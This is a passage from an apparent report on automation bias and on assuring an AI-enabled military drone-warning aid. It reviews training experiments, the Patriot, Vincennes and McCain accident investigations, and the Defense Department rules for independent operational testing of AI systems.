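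Small groups are a problem here too. If 18 of 20 crews pass after one month and 14 of another 20 pass after six, a standard statistical test cannot rule out chance. Testers can learn more from the same crews by recording how long each took to find the drone, since a pass mark treats a crew that took five seconds the same as one that took 29. Until it has such results, the army could run a refresher every month and lengthen the interval only if crews due for one still pass with the aid switched off.

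## Controlled experiments on training and reliance

A refresher that concentrates on misses might make crews search harder. Researchers can check this by randomly assigning people to different kinds of training and then giving everyone the same test. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly with students at simple simulators. The results suggest that people watch an aid more carefully after seeing it fail, at least for the kind of failure they have seen. Warnings and reminders have had less effect.

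### Errors that the aid creates

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its performance justifies. It leads to errors of omission and commission. A person makes an omission error by failing to notice a problem that the aid did not report. For example, an operator who stops looking for drones that the aid has not flagged is likely to miss one. A person makes a commission error by following the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a crew chief sounds the alarm because the aid flagged a drone, although the camera plainly shows a gull. Complacency, meaning too little monitoring or checking of the aid, can contribute to both kinds of error.

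People also miss things when they have no aid, so Linda Skitka and her team tested whether the aid itself caused the misses. In *Automation*, a study for NASA, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes on a personal computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and which button to press. The researchers told these students that the map and gauges were always right but the aid was sometimes wrong.

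The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students who had it followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly about 89% of the time compared with 84% for the others, because the aid helped so much with the events it handled properly. An army might accept that trade-off if every event mattered equally, but at the base, one missed hostile drone could do more damage than many slow responses to birds.

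The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent, but they still failed to watch for the events it missed. Teaching the warning aid's crew its exact miss rate would therefore not ensure that they kept searching the sky. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though a correlation among 39 people can't show whether the attitude caused the errors.

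### Warnings, reminders and a second person

In a second experiment with the same simulator, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked as 48 single pilots and 48 pairs. Some were taught that they could check the aid's directions against the instruments, and others that they had to check them. A third group was also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared beside every direction.

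Only the explanation measurably reduced errors, and it reduced only commission errors. Crews who heard it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directions, compared with 3.84 for crews given the ordinary instructions and 3.31 for crews told that they must check. Compared with the ordinary instructions, the explanation reduced the average by about a third, or three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a short briefing. However, crews who heard it still followed more than two in five of the wrong directions. Crews averaged 1.85 omission errors out of six, and none of the remedies changed this significantly.

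Adding a second person did not help either, which is discouraging for a two-person crew. But the experiment was a harsh test, because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and were not assigned any part of the display to watch. A specific duty, such as the crew chief's radar search during camera checks, may work better than a general duty to assist, but Skitka's team did not test this. Until someone does, the aid's assurance case should not count the crew chief's presence alone as a safeguard against misses.

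Professional pilots can make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave airline-style scenarios to pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits and made some of them accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only by searching the data afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. Some pilots remembered seeing confirming signals that had not been there, which is another reason to replay recordings in interviews.

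In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. Training could still be useful without preventing every error. Skitka's briefing did not prevent commission errors, but an hour-long course that removed a third of them would still be worth giving to soldiers.

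### Practising with failures

In simple practice, the aid usually works. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested what happens when it fails during training. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and excluded one who ignored the instructions. When something broke, an aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could also call up tank levels and flow rates to check for themselves.

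All the students first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the instructors warned them all that it could fail. For one group, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other, it did not respond to two of the ten, and the instructors made sure afterwards that the students knew what they had missed. Both groups then worked through 14 more faults over 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

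At the first miss, eight of the ten students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the fault in time (80 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 44 to 97 per cent), against two of the 11 who had practised with misses (18 per cent; 2 to 52 per cent). Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but with such small groups the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The results for the second miss support the same interpretation. By then the students who had only heard the warning had experienced one miss, and their error rate fell to 22 per cent, close to the 18 per cent of the others. They had learned from that miss what the warning had not taught them, but at the base the first miss could be a hostile drone.

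The practice did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave its false diagnosis, 74 per cent of all students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, while those who accepted it had looked at 49 per cent. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so more checking would not have helped them.

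An earlier study by the Berlin group, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, used the opposite arrangement. The aid gave false diagnoses during training, and the students then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. That is sensible when one function really is weaker than another, but it means a course has to stage a failure of each.

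The crew sees the warning aid's false alarms every night but rarely learns when the aid has missed a drone. The Berlin evidence suggests that experiencing false alarms would not make the crew look for drones the aid has not flagged. The course therefore needs staged misses, after which an instructor shows the crew the recording and points out the drone.

Training also needs staged screen freezes, because a freeze is a different kind of failure. In another process-control simulation, some people suddenly lost a reliable aid and others suddenly got a wrong answer from it. Both groups did worse, but the wrong answer damaged accuracy much more. A frozen screen is closer to the wrong answer than to the lost aid, which is more like a screen going black.

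The order of good and bad experience may matter as well. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used a reliable aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures had a stronger influence than trouble-free use. This suggests that one staged failure in refresher training could offset a good deal of trouble-free use, but the study does not show how long the effect would last.

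Extra vigilance takes time. In the quiet periods before a fault, students who had practised with misses called up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group. An operator at the quiet base has time for the extra checks, but beside the rubbish tip they would take time from the camera checks. Instructors could also stage so many misses that crews stopped acting on correct flags, so a test of the course must count both the misses that crews fail to catch and the correct flags they ignore.

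### Knowing about AI in general

Armed forces also hope that general education about AI will improve judgement. The largest experiment on this question is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). Horowitz and Kahn showed aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked whether each one was friendly or hostile. Participants learned three identifying features, practised five times with feedback, and then judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

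In the statistical model, people with the least knowledge of AI, experience with it and familiarity with it changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

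The advice was right half the time, however, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. The accuracy of their changes rose from around 50 per cent among those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. But the researchers measured knowledge of AI rather than teaching it, so something else about people who know AI well could explain the result. Only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, and the model as a whole explained very little of why people switched.

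If the curve does reflect cause and effect, a short lecture on AI could do harm by making wary recruits overconfident. That is a reason to test such a lecture before adding it to the course on the warning aid, where the hour might be better spent on staged misses.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later used the same task to make the most direct comparison between soldiers and civilians. In May 2025 they gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university.

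In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets were no better than civilians at accepting good advice, rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials against 45.1 per cent for civilians. Both figures may be too high. The study was meant to count only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but its total of 516 trials for the cadets is close to the 524 expected if it had included every easier trial with AI advice. Some of the apparent rejections may be trials in which the aid agreed with a correct first answer and the person kept it.

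The researchers suggest that military training helped lower the cadets' error rate, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets had chosen a military career and won a place at West Point, rather than being assigned there at random. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become familiar. They were better at the task itself, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The difference in errors remained after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it, but no adjustment can remove the effects of the three-year interval or of selection.

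In that analysis, knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which seems to conflict with the curve in the larger study. The two results could both be right, because the analysis of the cadets tested only for a straight-line relationship and had only 870 trials. For now, general knowledge of AI is weak evidence that an operator will rely on a particular aid correctly.

The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. The description made little difference to the civilians. In the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the one described as still being tested. An army that briefs its crews on the warning aid's test record can expect some of them to act on the briefing, so the briefing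 needs to be accurate and describe the version they are using.

### Whether the pair beats the machine

A crew could follow wrong advice less often and still do worse than the software would alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of more than a hundred experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Pairs tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. The systems in those experiments are now old, and with stronger AI, more pairs would do worse than the AI alone.

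The camera gives the warning aid's operator information that the flag does not contain, an advantage that many of the people in such experiments lacked. The operator should therefore be better than the aid at telling a flagged gull from a drone, and combining the two should improve performance on that task. The aid is probably better at watching 200 objects through the night. A test of the crew should also score the aid on its own, so that the army can see which parts of the job the people improve.

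In its DASH experiments, which began in 2025, the US Air Force has studied battle managers working with software that proposes courses of action. The service reported that the software produced options much faster than people working without it. Speed and the number of options are poor measures of reliance. To measure reliance, experimenters would have to mix unsound options with sound ones and count how often experienced officers chose an unsound option and how often they rejected a sound one.

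Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, note that many systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check whether people do. They add that a person may also overrule a machine that is right. In their example, an AI that is 95 per cent reliable but hard for its user to correct could perform worse in practice than one that is 90 per cent reliable and works well with its user.

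### Novices and experts

Experience did not prevent people from making errors when they relied on automation, and the results differ on whether it made those errors less likely. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from an AI made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and that the less experienced were more likely to follow them. Among the airline pilots, however, the more experienced were more prone to omission errors.

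These findings may concern different skills. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms has good grounds to reject a bad suggestion, but a pilot who has flown thousands of hours with reliable automation has had little reason to look for what it misses. If so, veteran air defence operators would be better than recruits at dismissing the warning aid's false alarms, but might get worse at finding unflagged drones the longer they used it. An army that used experienced crews only as instructors and exempted them from refresher training would then exclude the people who most needed practice with staged misses. None of the experiments described here tested this directly.

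### What these results can support in an assurance case

Most of the evidence on training comes from students who had used the simulator for a few hours. They had little to lose, and none of them was tested hours into a night shift. The Berlin students earned 40 euros each, and the cadets received a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks for a survey that took about 12 minutes. Fear of an attack might make a real crew more careful, or more likely to hastily accept whatever the screen shows.

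The mix of events in the simulators also differed from that at the base. In Skitka's simulator, about 94 per cent of the aid's messages were correct, so people had good reason to follow them. Only about one in six of the warning aid's flags is correct. Its crew may therefore be less likely than the students to follow a false flag and more likely to ignore a true one, and the experiments on commission errors provide little evidence about either tendency. The results on omission errors should transfer better because the warning aid, like the aids in both simulators, misses only a small share of what it should report.

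The assurance case can cite these experiments to justify the course's present form. They support the argument that staged misses are worth including, that a warning alone is not enough, and that practice with one kind of failure does not prepare crews for another. Reviewers can also use them as defeaters. If the case claims that crews will notice a missed drone because the manual warns them about misses, a reviewer can point to the eight students in ten who had a similar warning and noticed nothing in time.

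These experiments cannot support any of the pass marks, which need trials with the army's own crews and equipment. They also cannot show that the benefit of practice lasts, because Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the same day they trained them. The National Academies expected this gap to take time to close. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reproduces their timetable of research needs, which places training to calibrate people's expectations of autonomous teammates six to ten years away.

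An army could run its own trial without waiting for that research. It could randomly assign equal numbers of crews to the standard course and to the same course with staged misses, then test everyone a month later with an unflagged drone near the end of a night shift. If the benefit were as large as in Berlin, about ten crews in each group would probably be enough to detect it. If staged misses cut the failure rate only from 50 to 30 per cent, the army would need more than 90 crews in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference, and Helmer and colleagues estimate that tests of most systems can recruit tens of participants at best. A trial with 20 crews might therefore find no benefit even if the practice worked. Since a staged miss takes only a recording and a few minutes of an instructor's time, the army could reasonably keep it in the course after an inconclusive result, provided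 that crews with the extra practice were no worse at acting on correct flags.

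## Accident investigations

The students in those experiments lost little when an aid misled them. Accident inquiries describe what happened when crews on duty worked with automation that was wrong or confusing, and sometimes what their service already knew about the problem. Three American cases have official findings detailed enough to compare with an assurance case: the Patriot missile engagements of 2003, the shooting down of an airliner by USS Vincennes in 1988, and the collision of USS John S. McCain in 2017. None of the automated systems involved used machine learning, so the cases are evidence about crews, training and procedures, not about how learned software fails.

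### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq its main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that it did this well. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

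The fullest public account of the crews is John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the effort to improve crews' vigilance after the accidents. The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before any engagement, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Some time later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

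The standby rule had changed the function allocation, so that an order to bring the launchers to ready, which sounded like preparation, had become the decision to fire. The man who gave the order either did not know this or forgot. An assurance case should therefore treat a fix made after an accident as a new procedure that needs its own test. Here, testers could have put a false track on a headquarters team's screen and asked the team what would happen if it brought the launchers to ready.

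The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. First, the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, Patriot batteries exchanged little information with other air defence systems, so a crew could be working almost alone. Third, crews operated Patriot in a way suited to a heavy missile attack, but there were some 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq and only nine enemy missiles. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

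According to Hawley, the Army congratulated itself on Patriot after the Gulf War of 1991, became complacent and trusted automatic mode too much. He does not judge how well Patriot worked against Iraqi missiles, which remains controversial. After the war the Army shortened the training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews. An Army board of inquiry later criticised the courses for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew that completed the drills counted as ready for duty.

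An assurance case written in 2002 could not have relied on the 1991 engagements or the crews' certificates to show that an ordinary crew would stop Patriot from engaging a friendly aircraft in automatic mode. The engagements were evidence about hitting missiles, and the certificates were evidence about completing procedural steps. Several defeaters were already available. Identification had failed in exercises, crews had described close calls in 1991, and similar incidents had occurred in operational tests. Hawley had summarised the research on people and automation in a 1992 paper, and had unsuccessfully urged the Army's system and training developers to be cautious with automatic mode.

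No test could have shown that Patriot misclassified friendly aircraft rarely enough. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, and even one error per million observations would produce an average of three errors in three million. But testers could have staged the error and measured how crews responded. With the launchers disarmed, they could have flown a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder towards ordinary crews who had no warning, and counted how many stopped the engagement. Testing a few dozen crews would have been enough to produce a useful estimate.

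Patriot had failed in a different way in 1991, when an Iraqi missile hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on software and military accidents, recounts that the computer lost precision when it ran for long periods. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. An assurance case would have had to state that assumption, and anyone could have checked it by asking a crew.

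The inquiries into the 2003 accidents blamed different things. According to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*, US Central Command attributed the loss of the Tornado to its faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Philip Coyle, a former head of the operational test office, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if Patriot could not tell a missile from an aeroplane, it needed much stricter rules on when to fire.

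Central Command's finding clears the crew but undermines any claim that the procedures were adequate. Hawley's account should be treated with some caution because it vindicates his own warning. But the Defense Science Board, which had no such stake, also criticised the training and called for more operator control.

The Army has since added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer, and that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

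### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Many people first suspected the ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings from the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, that pointed to the crew. Pentagon sources told the magazine that sailors had misread the radar data under the pressure of combat and passed faulty information to Captain Will Rogers, who ordered the missiles fired.

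According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that the airliner was at 10,000 feet, climbing, and inside its air corridor. But according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain, Rogers, was fighting surface vessels when he received a report that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off and was heading for his ship.

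The mistaken account of the aircraft persisted well after the engagement. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its usual corridor. His statement cannot settle who made which mistake, because it does not record what each sailor told the captain. It does suggest that a wrong report can reach senior leaders and the public when nobody compares it with the recorded data.

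One attempt to check the report also failed. The officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look for the aircraft in the published flight schedule. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the sailor missed it because the room was dark, the flight crossed a time zone, and the flight was late. At about the same time a gun jammed, and the captain turned the ship so hard that loose objects flew across the room.

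The key claim was that the crew could tell a climbing airliner from an attacking fighter while also fighting ships, and that the captain would hear what the radar had recorded. Good evidence about the radar could not have supported this claim. If the leaked findings were right, the claim was false even though the radar data was sound that day. Information had to pass from the radar to a screen, from the screen to an operator, and from the operator to the captain. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time and errors were independent, the captain would get a true report only about 86 per cent of the time.

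A realistic test would have put a full crew in a darkened room, staged a surface fight, and flown a late airliner along a published route. Testers would have recorded the screens and the crew's voices and compared what was shown with what was said, second by second. A small trial would have been enough to test the flight schedule, with a sailor looking up a delayed flight in dim light and the times listed in another time zone. Failing to find a flight under those conditions is poor evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The warning aid's procedure has the same weakness if an operator who cannot focus the camera reports "hostile" because nothing has ruled out a drone.

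*Machine Failing* objects to the division between human and machine error, arguing that software can meet all its technical requirements and still fail the people who use it. The objection is fair, because a sailor may misread a screen through stress, poor training or a bad display, and each cause has a different remedy. The Navy could not have identified the right remedy from a test that recorded only whether the captain fired.

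### USS John S. McCain, 2017

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the McCain, a destroyer steered with touch-screen controls, was approaching the crowded Singapore Strait. In the timeline of the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the critical sequence begins at 4:36 a.m., when the commanding officer ordered the crew to switch from automatic steering to a backup manual mode. The crew wanted more intuitive control, according to Naval Technology's *US Navy to replace touchscreens with mechanical controls*. The mode also removed a safeguard against accidentally moving the steering to another station.

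At 5.19 the commanding officer saw the helmsman struggling to hold course and adjust the throttles at the same time. He ordered the sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the throttles. At 5.20 and 39 seconds the steering moved to the lee helm as well. No supervisor had ordered this or knew about it. The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder, and when the rudder returned to the centre the ship began to turn left. He reported that he had lost steering, although it still worked from the lee helm. The commanding officer then ordered the crew to slow the ship, but the lee helmsman slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which tightened the turn. The ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC 199 seconds after the steering had moved, and ten sailors died.

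The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that the Navy's ineffective oversight of the ship had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. PassageMaker, a boating magazine, reprinted the board's 27 findings. They include that the design of the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely. The written bridge procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and the training did not ensure that sailors could do so. Several sailors were acutely tired. Nobody pressed the emergency button that would have given the crew back control.

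The Navy's report found that several of the sailors were on loan from USS Antietam, whose steering controls were significantly different, and had not learned enough about the McCain's. It also found that the people responsible for qualifying the watch team lacked knowledge of the system, and that the most senior officer in charge of training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering. A Department of Defense statement adds that nobody on the bridge, including the commanding officer, had been properly trained to use the console after a steering failure.

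When the Navy let these sailors stand watch, it relied on an unstated claim that a qualified team could move steering and throttle control between stations and recover from a loss of steering. The crew's check the previous afternoon was sound evidence that the rudder worked. But the sailors' qualifications were weak evidence that the team could do what the Navy assumed, because the people who granted them could not judge that skill.

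A reviewer could have found the first gap by reading the procedure and looking for the steps that transfer control. Finding the second gap required a trial with an ordinary watch team, including borrowed sailors, late at night and in the backup mode that crews actually used. Testers in a simulator could have moved steering control to the next station without telling anyone, then timed the recovery. On the McCain, another station took control after 142 seconds, which was too late, so the time limit for passing would have had to be much shorter.

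The warning aid could fail in much the same way. An operator who moves between bases is in a similar position to the sailors from the Antietam, and control of the radar search shifts during a busy moment, as control of the McCain's steering did. The spoken handover in the draft procedure is meant to prevent a silent transfer, but testers should also check whether crews still use the aid in whatever mode they prefer.

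Investigators drew different lessons from the same three minutes. All three causes the Navy listed concerned what the crew did or did not know. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reports that Singapore's Transport Ministry cited a "series of missteps" by the crew and insufficient action by the tanker. A service that read only those findings might have retrained its sailors and kept the screens. The NTSB also recommended written steps for every transfer, proof that sailors could perform them, and use of an established design standard. The Navy decided to return to mechanical throttles, which let a sailor see or feel whether both throttles are moving together.

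### How far the lessons apply to AI

Most of the difficulties in these cases did not depend on how the software reached its decisions. A crew has to judge quickly whether to believe a classification, both when engineers wrote the rules and when the software learned them from recordings. A missing step, a misleading order or a course that teaches only drills would do as much harm with the warning aid as it did with Patriot. *Machine Failing* accepts that AI will bring new risks but argues that past software accidents should be the foundation for understanding them.

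Lessons about particular faults are less likely to carry over. After 2003 the Army could add incidents like those in Iraq to its training. An update to the warning aid could make such lessons obsolete, so crews using the aid would also need to practice handling failures that have never happened in service.

Learned software might also cope better in the ambiguous conditions where Hawley found Patriot's algorithms "brittle". If it made fewer mistakes, crews would have less experience of catching them, and the laboratory findings on over-reliance suggest that they would watch less carefully.

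Sources also disagree about whether better preparation could have prevented these accidents. Hawley calls the Patriot losses "normal accidents", sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in certain complex systems. Hawley thinks people supervise automation so poorly over long periods that expecting them to do it reliably is often unreasonable. *Machine Failing* traces accidents to decisions made earlier, when developers heard too little from operators, and predicts that involving operators sooner would reduce accidents. Its main positive example is a single case, software that developers upgraded during the 2021 Kabul airlift.

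The evidence supports each view for a different part of the problem. The McCain's missing instructions and the ambiguous launcher order were specific faults that a cheap test could have found. Boredom is harder to remove. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the crews' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and a minute of panic, and no training course will keep an operator fully alert through that. For the warning aid, the assurance case should assume the crew will sometimes fail and include another safeguard, such as the gunners' own check with air traffic control.

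### Hindsight, missing counts and withheld reports

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which makes the decisive clue look more obvious than it was. Hawley made this criticism of the Army board, and it applies equally to the tests proposed here, because it is easy to design a trial for an accident that has already happened. In 2002 the Army would have had to pick a failed transponder from a long list of possible faults, although its own exercises had given it good reason to put that one near the top. The combination of events aboard the Vincennes would have been much harder to predict.

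Accident reports also rarely count the occasions when nothing went wrong. Hawley notes that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, almost one in five, hit friendly aircraft. Across 41,000 coalition flights, that is about one loss per 20,000. Neither figure is the crews' error rate. To calculate it, the Army would need to know how often crews stopped the system from engaging a friendly aircraft it had misclassified. The Navy would likewise need to know how often destroyer crews transferred steering without trouble. An accident can disprove a claim that a failure never happens, but it cannot establish a success rate such as nine crews in ten.

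Much of the record is not public. The Defense Science Board published a summary of its Patriot study but kept the full report classified. According to the summary, investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. An Army briefing meant to spread the lessons quickly did not state the causes of the accidents explicitly, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Navy had parts of the NTSB's McCain report redacted. A contractor who relies on the public versions could therefore miss the most important defeater.

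Discipline can also affect what witnesses tell investigators. In the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Secretary of Defense approved the findings but told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure. Witnesses who expect punishment may say less about their own confusion, which course designers most need to know about.

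Incidents involving newer, AI-enabled tools call for the same care. Investigators cannot conclude that such a tool contributed to a mistake just because the unit had it. An inquiry would have to determine which software version was running, what it displayed, what the crew reported and whether the report changed the commander's decision. Until there are official findings on those questions, an assurance case should not cite the incident as evidence for or against the software. The army can make such an inquiry possible by preserving the warning aid's logs and recordings after every incident.

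## Operational tests by independent testers

Operational testers look for weaknesses before they cause an accident. Their results could be the strongest evidence in the warning aid's assurance case, because the contractor would not choose the crews or drones used in the tests.

### The rules that keep testers independent

The operational test office gets its authority from Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) traces the office's duties to laws from 1983 and 1986 meant to ensure that weapons work in combat, whatever other pressures affect their purchase.

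The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) contains the detailed rules. Each service's operational test agency reports directly to the chief of that service. The contractor's employees may take part in a test only in the roles the service plans to give them in real operations. For example, a contractor's technician whom the army intends to station at the base to restart the warning aid may restart it during the test, but an engineer who will stay at the factory may not sit beside the operator and explain the flags.

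Testers must use trained operators and equipment that represents what the service will field. The instruction defines a software system to include its training and manuals, and its definition of operational suitability includes training requirements, manpower and the human interface. The testers could therefore find the warning aid unsuitable because its training course is poor, even if the software meets its specification.

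The operational test office supervises only the systems on its oversight list, which had 173 entries on September 30, 2025. The office must approve the test plan and resources for these systems before testing begins. If the agency running the test cannot complete the plan, the office must agree to any changes. If required data are lost, the test remains incomplete unless the office waives the requirement. The office and the agency then analyse the results separately. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the office has sent its report to the Secretary and Congress, but the programme can proceed even if the report is unfavourable.

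The warning aid would probably cost too little to count as a major programme. The office can still choose to oversee systems that attract strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or that provide a critical combat capability, and counter-drone equipment might qualify. If the office did not oversee the aid, the army's own agency would test it without the office's approval of the test plan.

### The manual for AI

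The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The instruction, issued the same day, refers to this manual as 5000.97, but the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has no manual with that number. A test planner who copies the reference will therefore cite a manual number that does not exist.

As of July 2026, the list showed no amendment to Manual 5000.101. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* likewise dates the instruction to December 9, 2024. Both the manual and the instruction may change, since DOT&E has announced plans to overhaul its testing policy and manuals.

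The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled. The warning aid uses supervised learning if its makers labelled the objects in the training recordings as birds, friendly aircraft or hostile aircraft. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, which produces text or images. The department intends to extend the manual to these methods when test procedures for them mature.

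Suppose the contractor adds a language model that writes a summary of the night for the next crew. The general instruction still requires a realistic test of the whole system with trained operators, but the manual's special procedures do not cover the summaries. If the model left out a fault that the outgoing crew had reported, the next crew could start its watch unaware of it. The army would have to write its own test for the summaries, perhaps by planting a few important events and checking whether the summaries mention them.

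The manual does not require an assurance case. It comes closest when it tells testers to work with the programme manager on contracts that give them access to documents on safety, software and mission assurance. It also requires testers to collect evidence and develop a rationale for the system's performance across the full range of operating conditions, which is much of what an assurance case contains.

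The testers could therefore follow every rule without looking at the claims in the warning aid's case. They might report that crews "responded adequately to system faults" when the case depends on how many noticed the frozen screen within thirty seconds. To prevent this, the programme manager should write the claims and their pass marks into the test strategy, which must already describe how testers will evaluate the human-machine team. The contract should also require the developer to hand over the case before the testers finish their plan.

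Not requiring testers to follow the assurance case has some advantage, because if they tested only the developer's claims, they could miss a danger the developer had overlooked. Testers should read the claims and defeaters, then add their own tests. Someone must also revise the case after testing, a job the manual assigns to no one.

### Eight human-machine items

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 lists eight matters that testers must evaluate, in addition to the general measures in its companion manual on test strategies, *DoDM 5000.100* (2024). The table applies these eight matters to the warning aid.

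| Item | Question about the warning aid | What testers would record |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What are the crew and the aid meant to do, and what could stop them? | Who does each task, compared with the function allocation |
| Usability | Can the operator read the display and work the camera at night? | Wrong selections, delays and answers to a usability questionnaire |
| Accuracy, response time and workload | Does the alarm sound in time, and how many flags can the crew handle? | Correct and false alarms, seconds to each alarm, flags left waiting |
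| Ability to predict and interpret the system | Does the operator know what the aid will flag, including in conditions outside its normal range? | Predictions about familiar and unfamiliar objects |
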